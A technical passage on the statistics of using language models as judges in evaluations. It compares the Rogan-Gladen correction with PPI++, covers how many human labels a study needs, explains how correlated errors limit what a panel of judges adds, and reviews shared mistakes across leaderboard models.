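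Both versions require the labelled answers to come from the same population as the unlabelled ones, so each evaluated model needs human labels on its own answers. This is true even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity never change. The judge in the example overstates a model's accuracy by two points when the true accuracy is 70% and by ten points when it is 50%, but understates it by six points when it is 90%. Subtracting the two points measured on the first model from the 90% model's raw score of 84% would give 82%, which is further from the true accuracy.

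Fiedler shows that reusing one model's labels for another in PPI++ gives an unbiased estimate only if λ is 1 ÷ J, which turns the formula into the Rogan-Gladen correction. Choosing between PPI++ and Rogan-Gladen is therefore partly a choice between collecting labels for every model and trusting that the judge's error rates carry over from one model to another.

If researchers have labels for every model, PPI++ is the better method. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples even the original prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. It also shows that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest possible variance. For the example, with 200 human labels and 10,000 judged answers, the paper's formulas give a standard error of 4.2 points for Rogan-Gladen, 2.9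 for the original prediction-powered estimate and 2.6 for PPI++. The human labels alone would give 3.2, so the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise here than using the human labels alone.

### What a low J does to the estimate

The reason is visible in the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate. If the judge grades n answers, and people have labelled m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers, the variance is approximately

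(p(1 − p)/n + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀) ÷ J²

where p is the raw pass rate, s₁ the sensitivity and s₀ the specificity. The three terms are the uncertainty in the pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Dividing by J stretches the estimate back to its true scale, and it stretches the noise by the same factor, so the variance grows as 1/J².

The table below is for a model with 70% accuracy and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. Humans label a random sample of 200 of the model's answers, and the judge labels an unlimited number. The human labels alone would estimate the model's accuracy with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points.

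| J | Standard error, Rogan-Gladen | Standard error, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.8 | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 0.6 | 4.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.3 | 11.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 0.1 | 35.2 points | 3.2 points |

As J falls, PPI++ gives the judge less weight and approaches the precision of the human labels alone, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate becomes useless. Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be for the Rogan-Gladen correction to be more precise than human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and even then the correction is more precise only for models whose accuracy is not too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot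 answers.

That comparison counts all the labels against one model. If twenty models can share the same 200 labels, the correction needs far fewer human labels per model than human grading does, so it matters a lot whether the annotator's error rates carry over from one model to another.

### A comparison that came out backwards

Fiedler first tested this by simulation. Two models differed by five points in true accuracy, and the judge's J was 0.3 on one model and at least 0.3 on the other. The bias of the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates grew with the difference in J. Once that difference reached 0.3, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. In a second set of simulations, the difference in J stayed at 0.05 while J itself varied, and the shared correction's intervals missed the true gap too often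 even when J was moderate. In both sets, the intervals from PPI++ with labels for each model contained the true gap close to the intended 95% of the time. However, the simulated data fitted the assumptions of PPI++ exactly, so it could perform worse on real data.

The real test used MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with an answer key. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. Each judge saw the question and the model's reasoning without its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler measured the judges' errors on a random third of the questions. The shared correction applied the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers to both models, as a company might when comparing a new model with one it has already checked. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models.

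Gemma 3 was truly ahead by 0.3 points in math and by 4.8 points in biology. The table gives J on each model's answers and the estimated lead of Gemma 3 in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Lead, raw scores | Lead, shared Rogan-Gladen | Lead, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.49) | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.61) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
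| Math, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.76) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 0.38 (0.28 to 0.49) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) | 0.53 (0.42 to 0.64) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

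In biology, the shared correction put the better model 22 to 33 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. The raw scores already put the worse model ahead, and dividing by Qwen's J made its lead two to three times larger. Qwen's error rates did not apply to Gemma 3, mainly because the sensitivity differed. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Some of those rejections may have been reasonable, because the judges graded the reasoning while the answer key records only the final choice, and a model can choose correctly after a poor explanation.

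Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left almost no information. With Mistral Large as the judge, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of Gemma 3's lead in biology was −0.2 points, with an interval from −64 to 53. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the lead, probably in large part because of an unlucky split of the questions. When J is close to zero, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human-labelled third, and the estimates for both judges used the same third, so an unlucky split would have affected both.

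The math results show that checking J can miss a problem with sharing a correction. The difference in J between the two models was −0.12 with Mistral Large (interval −0.25 to 0.02) and −0.03 with Gemma 4 31B (−0.14 to 0.08). Both intervals include zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its interval, but only as warning signs. Checking the difference also requires human labels on both models, so sharing saves less labeling than intended.

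A raw comparison can also be right by luck. In law, Mistral Large overrated both models by about 39 points. For example, it scored Gemma 3 at 72% when its true accuracy was 33%. Because the two errors were almost equal, the raw lead of 2.5 points nearly matched the true lead of 2.6.

### The factor-of-two limit

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that if a judge is no better than the model it evaluates, even the best correction of its verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision.

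The theorem assumes that both the reference labels and the judge's verdicts are yes-or-no, and that people label a random sample of the evaluated model's answers. It also requires the estimate to be unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are. "No better" means that the judge's verdicts match the reference labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly. This condition is natural when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

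The proof has two parts. Three unknown numbers describe the situation completely: the model's accuracy, the judge's sensitivity and its specificity. A standard result in statistics, the Cramér-Rao bound, gives the lowest variance that any unbiased estimate can have, based on how much information the data carry about the unknowns. Dorner and colleagues calculate the bound for this case and find that it equals the variance of PPI++ with the best λ. No unbiased method can do better. With unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is then worth

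1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference labels.

The second part shows that ρ² can't exceed one half. If a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and a judge also makes 10 mistakes, the judge is most useful when it catches all 10 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 10 correct ones. Even then, half of its 20 rejections are mistaken, so ρ² is 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8. As the model's accuracy and the judge's agreement both approach 100%, the value of a label approaches 2 but never reaches it. The full proof covers every possible specificity for each combination of accuracy and agreement, and no arrangement does better.

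Shared mistakes make the judge much less useful. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and the model being evaluated correctly answers every question the judge would, plus some others. The judge then makes every mistake the model makes, so it marks all of the model's wrong answers as correct. Dorner and colleagues show that, in this case, adding the judge's labels makes each human label worth at most 1.125 human labels used alone.

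With human labels on the model's own answers and unlimited judge verdicts, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone. Its variance is therefore lower only if ρ² is above one half, which the theorem rules out when the judge is no better than the model.

Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges on MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro. The value of a human label stayed below 2 except when these judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It often stayed below 2 even when the judge was better than the model it graded, so the theorem's condition is not the only reason for small savings. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades.

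Larger savings in labels are possible when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helps somewhat, though the limit of 2 still holds for PPI++ under a similar condition. Sampling separately within subjects could also help if the judge is much better in some of them, but when GPT-4 judged Claude, the savings didn't exceed the limit in any of MMLU's 57 subjects.

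The theorem counts only labels on the evaluated model's own answers. A researcher who already knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity on those answers would need no new labels. Error rates measured on other models' answers remove the need for new labels only if they also hold for the new model's answers.

### How many human labels to buy

The same correlation determines how many labels a study needs. If people label n of N judged answers, PPI++ is about as precise as human labels alone would be with

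effective labels = n ÷ (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates n, the number of human labels a study must collect, from the number of effective labels it needs. A study with a ρ² of 0.70 and 2,000 judged answers needs 65 human labels to match 200. Judging more answers would reduce n only slightly, because n cannot fall below 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60.

A ρ² of 0.70 is optimistic for many judges. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 has a ρ² of 0.375 on the 70% model, so the same study would need 130 labels. Researchers have to estimate ρ² from a pilot study or earlier work, and if they overestimate it, the study will be too small. If they plan for 0.70 and the true value is 0.50, their 65 labels are equivalent to about 126 instead of 200.

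Researchers can also collect more human labels where the judge is weakest. Kim considers two groups of 500 items, with ρ² values of 0.8 and 0.3. The smallest design that matches 200 human labels uses 33 labels in the first group and 61 in the second. The saving over a uniform sample is modest. It reached 12.9% when the two values were 0.8 and 0.1, but was only about 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3.

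*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) offers a rule of thumb for small studies, based on simulations and built into a software package called evalstats. The paper recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or prompt being compared, and the package reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15. A judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4. At that threshold, adding the judge's scores makes the human labels as informative as about 1.5 times as many human labels alone. Below 0.2, analyzing the human labels alone is better. For yes-or-no labels, ρ² values of 0.4 and 0.2 correspond to kappas of roughly 0.6 and 0.4.

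With thirty labels, the statistical method may work properly, but the score is imprecise. For a model with 70% accuracy, 1,000 judged answers and a ρ² of 0.4, the 95% interval extends about 13 percentage points on either side of the estimate. A study of that size can detect only large differences between models.

The precision a study needs is therefore a better guide to the number of human labels than a fixed minimum. For the example judge and the 70% model, a 95% interval ten points wide takes about 320 human labels without the judge. With unlimited judge verdicts, it takes about 200 using PPI++ and 540 using the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues report that Rogan-Gladen needs only about 200 labels for the same judge when the raw pass rate is 30%. But a model that got everything wrong would have a 30% pass rate with this judge, and the interval is narrow partly because it is cut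 off at zero.

Scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 with the human labels, yet about 37% of tests on its uncorrected yes-or-no scores found a difference that did not exist, instead of the intended 5%. On rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that a small consistent bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

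A judge's bias can also hide a real difference. Arawjo constructed data for 60 interview-practice sessions in which a plainer writing style improved the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge favored longer text. The raw scores showed a difference of −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. People then labelled 15 items from each version. The judge's agreement with them, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.83, which would normally be reassuring. After correction, the estimated improvement was 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

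## How dependence between errors changes what a vote is worth

Correcting a judge's scores takes human labels, so researchers may instead add more judges and have them vote. The mathematical argument for voting goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785.

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that voters err independently and that each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, a larger group (with an odd number of voters, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three judges, 90% with nine, and 98% with 25.

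The theorem works because the share of correct votes in a large group settles close to each voter's probability of being right. If that probability is even slightly above one half, the correct side almost always wins. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if 100,000 voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority would be right with probability 0.99999999987. They think real electorates are obviously less reliable than this, and they attribute the overestimate to the independence assumption.

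A majority vote can be less accurate than a single judge even when errors are independent. If nine judges are each right 30% of the time, the majority is right 10% of the time. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone.

Independence is hard to secure because voters can make the same mistake without communicating. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government in late 2007 that asks its economic advisers whether a recession is coming and forbids them to talk to each other. If the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the advisers will make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists other causes of error that voters can share, such as concepts, methods or a noisy room. Model judges often receive the same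 prompt and have learned from many of the same web pages, even if they never see one another's verdicts.

### The effective number of votes

To see what correlation does to a panel, record each vote as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. A judge with error rate e has a variance of v = e(1 − e). The variance of an average of k votes is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by k². There are k variances, each equal to v, and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv, where ρ is the error correlation. Therefore

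variance of the average = (kv + k(k − 1)ρv) ÷ k² = v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ÷ k

An average of n independent votes has a variance of v ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people from one neighborhood, because neighbors tend to give similar answers. If some pairs of judges are more correlated than others, ρ is the mean correlation over all pairs. The formula is exact when all the judges have the same error rate and approximate when their error rates differ.

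Kohli measured a mean correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.128, or 2.18 votes. More judges of the same kind would add little, because the effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is about 2.6 here. The reason for the ceiling is easier to see if the variance is written as

ρv + (1 − ρ)v ÷ k

Adding judges shrinks the second term but has no effect on the first, which comes from the errors the judges share. The table gives the effective number of votes for panels of different sizes:

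| Judges | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.2 are worth more than any number of judges with a correlation of 0.391. Looking for judges that make different mistakes is therefore usually better than adding more of the same kind. Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached a similar conclusion in research on expert advice. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, they modelled sources that each give a numerical estimate, with correlated errors. They found that a set of such sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on its precision tend to be "remarkably low".

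The effective number also depends on what the votes are meant to estimate. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that the same 32 judges were worth about two votes when each label counted as right or wrong, but two to four when the aim was to reproduce the split in human opinion on each item.

### Why the effective number does not determine accuracy

The effective number of votes measures how much the share of wrong votes varies, but a majority vote depends only on whether that share is above one half. A panel with an effective number of 2.18 is therefore not necessarily as accurate as two or three independent judges.

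Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculated how much room this leaves. He considered three jurors who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between each pair. These figures determine how often any two jurors are both right, which is 0.75² + 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 60%. They don't determine how often all three are right. The table shows the distributions that give the least and most accurate majorities:

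| Jurors who are right | Least accurate majority | Most accurate majority |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 55% | 45% |
| Two | 15% | 45% |
| One | 30% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 10% |
| **Majority right** | **70%** | **90%** |

Two positively correlated juries can cast the same number of correct votes on average, yet one can be right more often than a jury of independent jurors, which would be right 84% of the time, and the other less often. In the less accurate jury, the majority is often right with three correct votes when two are enough, and wrong with one correct vote that makes no difference. In the more accurate jury, the majority is right by a single vote in half of all cases, and when it is wrong, every juror is wrong. Kaniovski also proves that correlation sometimes has no effect on the majority's accuracy.

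Larger panels can differ just as much for more ordinary reasons. Consider nine judges labelling yes-or-no items, each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, the probabilities that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine of them are right add up to the independence prediction:

17.15% + 26.68% + 26.68% + 15.56% + 4.04% = 90.1%

Now suppose that the judges sometimes copy. On 39.1% of items, one random draw decides all nine labels, and that draw is right 70% of the time. On the other items, the judges err independently. Each judge is still right 70% of the time. Any two judges share their result exactly on 39.1% of items and are independent on the rest, so their error correlation is 0.391. The majority's accuracy is

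0.391 × 0.70 + 0.609 × 0.901 = 0.274 + 0.549 = 82%

To find out how far to trust this panel when it is unanimous, calculate how often all nine judges are right and how often all nine are wrong:

all right = 0.391 × 0.70 + 0.609 × 0.70⁹ = 0.2737 + 0.0246 = 0.2983

all wrong = 0.391 × 0.30 + 0.609 × 0.30⁹ = 0.1173 + 0.0000 = 0.1173

A unanimous verdict is therefore right 0.2983 ÷ (0.2983 + 0.1173) ≈ 72% of the time. That is barely better than one judge, because most unanimous verdicts come from copying.

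In another panel, nobody copies, but some items are harder than others. On the 67% of items that are easy, each judge is right 90% of the time. On the other 33%, each is right only 29% of the time. The judges err independently within each group. A single judge's accuracy is

0.67 × 0.90 + 0.33 × 0.29 = 0.603 + 0.096 = 70%

The judges' errors are correlated over all items because a mistake by one judge suggests that the item is hard, which makes a mistake by another more likely. The covariance of their errors equals the variance of accuracy across items:

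0.67 × 0.33 × (0.90 − 0.29)² = 0.0823

Dividing by the variance of a single vote, 0.699 × 0.301 = 0.2104, gives a correlation of 0.391, the same as in the copying panel. But the majority does much worse. Nine judges who are each right 90% of the time reach the correct majority on 99.9% of easy items. Nine who are each right 29% of the time reach it on only 8.7% of hard items. Overall, the majority is right on

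0.67 × 0.999 + 0.33 × 0.087 = 0.669 + 0.029 = 70%

The eight extra judges add nothing to the accuracy of the first. Unanimity, on the other hand, is informative:

all right = 0.67 × 0.90⁹ + 0.33 × 0.29⁹ = 0.2596 + 0.0000 = 0.2596

all wrong = 0.67 × 0.10⁹ + 0.33 × 0.71⁹ = 0.0000 + 0.0151 = 0.0151

A unanimous verdict is right 94.5% of the time (0.2596 ÷ 0.2747). The judges are usually wrong on hard items, but they rarely all get the same hard item wrong, so nearly all unanimous verdicts are on easy items.

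| | Independent judges | Copying | Easy and hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one judge | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| Effective number of votes | 9 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| Items with a unanimous verdict | 4% | 42% | 27% |
| Accuracy of unanimous verdicts | 99.95% | 72% | 94.5% |

If we keep only the items on which a panel is unanimous, 28% of the copying panel's remaining labels are wrong, compared with 5.5% of the other panel's. With the other panel, though, this filter discards nearly all of the hard items.

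The majority vote of Kohli's judges was right on 72% of items, and their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, so the judges look more like the panel with easy and hard items than the copying panel. The comparison is rough because his task had three possible labels and his judges differed in accuracy. Researchers who have reference labels should measure the accuracy of majority and unanimous verdicts instead of inferring it from the correlation.

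### Difficult items or a shared cause

The two worked panels have different explanations, but such explanations are hard to distinguish using only the votes. Judges are exchangeable if swapping any of them would leave all the probabilities unchanged. De Finetti's theorem applies to exchangeable judges when the panel could be extended indefinitely with more judges of the same kind. It states that their votes behave exactly as if each item had its own probability α of a correct vote, and the judges voted independently with that probability. Dietrich and Spiekermann suggest reading α as how easy the task is.

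An equivalent description of the copying panel has no copying. In it, α is 1 on 27.4% of items, where every judge is right; 0 on 11.7%, where every judge is wrong; and 0.7 on the remaining 60.9%, where the judges are independent. Each possible set of votes has the same probability under both descriptions, so no amount of voting data could show whether the judges copied one another on the 11.7% or whether those items were too hard for them.

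Reference labels show how α is distributed. In 1,000 items, all nine judges would be wrong on about 117 in the copying panel but only about 15 in the panel with easy and hard items. Those counts would be enough to distinguish the two panels, but not to determine why any particular item had a low α.

Finding out why the judges make the same errors takes information from outside the panel. Kohli used disagreement among human annotators as a measure of difficulty and found that it accounted for only a small part of his panel's shortfall. That result counts against difficulty for people as the main explanation, but it doesn't prove that the models' errors have a common source, because some items may be easy for people and hard for language models. A more direct test is to change a suspected cause, for example by rewording the prompt that all the judges receive, and see whether the shared errors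 change.

How best to handle a shared error depends on its cause. An item that is hard for everyone may need an expert, but if the error comes from something these particular models share, a person or a different kind of model may correct it easily.

### When adding judges makes the majority worse

Philosophers have tried to save the jury theorem by assuming only that voters' errors are independent once their common causes are taken into account. If we already know what misleading evidence the voters shared, learning that one was wrong doesn't help us predict whether another was. But the theorem also assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the change makes this implausible. Even if voters are right more often than not over all questions, they will probably be wrong more often than not on questions where the shared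 evidence is misleading.

Suppose that the judges in the examples have an average accuracy of 70% and that α never falls below one half. The variance of α is then at most (1 − 0.7) × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.06, so the error correlation is at most 0.06 ÷ 0.21, or 0.29. If exchangeable judges with this accuracy have a correlation of 0.391, there must be some items on which each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. On those items, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

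Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore prove a different theorem. They assume that α exceeds one half by any amount at least as often as it falls short of one half by the same amount. Under this assumption, larger groups are at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches the share of questions on which α is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half. The copying panel meets this condition. Its accuracy rises from 70% with one judge to 82% with nine, and approaches 88% as more judges join.

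The panel with easy and hard items does not meet this condition, because α is 21 points below one half on a third of the items and is never 21 points above it. The majority is right on 71.8% of items with three judges, 69.8% with nine, and close to 67% with a very large number, so the best panel has three judges.

In slides for *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich gives an example of a much slower decline. Voters are right 99% of the time on the easy half of the problems and 49% on the difficult half, for an average of 74%. A small group is right about 75% of the time because it gets nearly half the difficult problems right. A very large group is right only half the time because it gets nearly all the difficult problems wrong. It takes about 10,000 voters for the majority's accuracy on the difficult problems to fall to 2%, so a test of small panels would miss the decline.

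### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the same question long before language model judges existed. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and the output of the majority of versions is used. Engineers hoped that the versions would contain different mistakes, so that the others would outvote any one that failed. The idea dates from 1978, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026), and cost mostly limited it to safety-critical systems. The post also reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

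Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled how independently written programs fail. For each possible input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose programs would fail on it. Choose two programmers at random, without any contact between them. The probability that both of their programs fail on input x is θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

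probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both would fail if their failures were independent. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. Choosing the programmers independently therefore doesn't make their programs fail independently. In the panel with easy and hard items, the formula predicts that two judges will both be wrong on 9.1% + 8.2% = 17.3% of items.

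When failures are rare, even a low correlation can make voting much less effective. Suppose that three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and that all the failures occur in the same 1% of inputs, where each program fails independently 10% of the time. The correlation between any two programs is only about 0.1, but both fail on 100 inputs in a million, when independence across all inputs would predict one. A majority vote among the three fails on 280 inputs in a million, compared with 1,000 for a single program and the three that independence would predict for the vote.

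Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe such a system, because the chance of joint failure probably varies from input to input. Their formula for the failure rate of a voting system uses the whole distribution of θ, as the calculation for the easy and hard items did.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They pointed out that two earlier experiments had assumed independence and treated any output on which two versions agreed as correct, so they could have missed shared faults. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other.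 Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold program" they had already tested extensively. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once.

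Varying difficulty is a plausible explanation. Knight and Leveson expected people to make similar mistakes in the same places, such as at boundary conditions. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Two programs in this experiment could fail on the same input in different ways, because each program returned 241 results per test and a discrepancy in any of them counted as a failure. A vote might still have produced the right output in some of those cases. Judges who assign yes-or-no labels don't have this protection, because two wrong judges always give the same label. On tasks with many possible labels, wrong judges may split their votes and let a correct minority win.

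The gold program might have had faults too. If it had been wrong on an input that all 27 programs handled correctly, all 27 would have appeared to fail. No more than eight ever appeared to fail on the same input, so such errors can't explain the joint failures.

### Correlation from wrong reference labels

Studies of model judges often have less reliable reference labels, and wrong labels can make independent judges look correlated. Suppose two judges label yes-or-no items, each is wrong on 10% of them, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that the reference labels are wrong on 5% of items, independently of the judges.

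A judge appears to be wrong if it errs on an item with a correct reference label, or if it is right on an item with a wrong one:

apparent error rate = 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.095 + 0.045 = 14%

Both judges appear to be wrong if both err on an item with a correct reference label, or if both are right on an item with a wrong one:

both appear wrong = 0.95 × 0.10² + 0.05 × 0.90² = 0.0095 + 0.0405 = 5%

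If the apparent errors were independent, both judges would appear wrong on 0.14², or 1.96%, of items. Phi is the excess divided by the variance of one judge's apparent errors:

phi = (0.0500 − 0.0196) ÷ (0.14 × 0.86) = 0.25

Both judges are right on four fifths of the items that both appear to get wrong. The Eckhardt-Lee formula applies here too, because an item with a wrong reference label is like a very hard item, on which good judges are marked wrong 90% of the time.

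The false correlation becomes stronger as judges improve, because accurate judges reject the same wrong labels. The table keeps the reference labels wrong on 5% of items and changes only the judges' true error rate. The last column gives the effective number of votes that a study would report for nine judges whose errors are truly independent:

| True error rate | Apparent error rate | Apparent phi | Apparent votes from nine judges |
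|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8% | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 14% | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 32% | 0.03 | 7.0 |

Errors in the reference labels could therefore make nine excellent judges appear to be worth fewer than two votes. For weaker judges, the effect is small. Kohli's judges disagreed with the reference label about a third of the time, so errors in a random 5% of the labels would explain very little of their correlation. A much larger share of the labels would have to be wrong to explain most of it.

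Wrong reference labels can also hide real correlation if they contain the judges' own mistakes. Suppose two judges make the same mistake on 5% of items, and each errs independently on 5% of the rest. Their true phi is 0.49. If the reference labels repeat the shared mistake, those items count as correct for both judges, and the measured phi falls to almost zero. This could happen if a related model wrote the reference labels, or if people hold the same misconception as the models.

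Rechecking the items on which every judge disagrees with the reference label is an easy way to find many of the wrong labels. Finding mistakes that the judges share with the reference label also requires checking a random sample of the items on which they agree.

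## Comparisons of many models' mistakes and the causes of overlap

The organizations that run public benchmarks often publish every model's answer to every question, so researchers can look for shared mistakes among hundreds of models without running any of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this with two leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM, which includes commercial models.

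For each pair of models, the researchers kept only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Two models picking at random among the wrong options would match a third of the time on Helm, where every question has four options, and 12.7% of the time on Hugging Face, where most have ten. On average, pairs matched 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than they would by chance.

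Some of the closest matches are easy to explain. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds image processing to the other's language abilities, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, did so 99.87% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. This suggests a common origin, but only the companies could confirm it.

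Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions, for a total of 1,800 pairs. People rated 450 of these pairs, and a model's error was its rating minus the human one. The errors of typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd human rating shifts every model's error in the same direction.

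The researchers also used the ratings to simulate a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model rates highest. With 20 firms using a mixture of models, about a fifth of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if firms chose at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the one-fifth figure includes agreement on correct decisions as well as shared mistakes.

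### Which models share the most wrong answers

Kim and colleagues used regression to find out which pairs of models match most often. The table shows how much each feature adds to the agreement rate when both models are wrong, in percentage points:

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.6 |

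On Helm, the accuracy of two models matters far more to how often their errors match than whether they share a developer. When both are wrong, two accurate models from different companies are expected to give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, compared with 62% for two average models from the same company. On the resumes, sharing a developer had no clear effect, but better raters again had more similar errors.

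These features explain 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm. The paper's standard errors are probably too small, because the regression treats 60,726 pairs of models as independent observations. The pairs come from only 349 models, so a single unusual model affects 348 of them.

### How a judge inflates weaker models' scores

Shared wrong answers can distort a judge's scores. To show how, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others, which imitates a judge that relies only on its own knowledge.

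Suppose the judge itself answers 80 of 100 questions correctly:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model gets right | 60 | 90 |
| Judge and model both right | 56 | 76 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 10 | 4 |
| **Score from the judge** | **66** | **80** |

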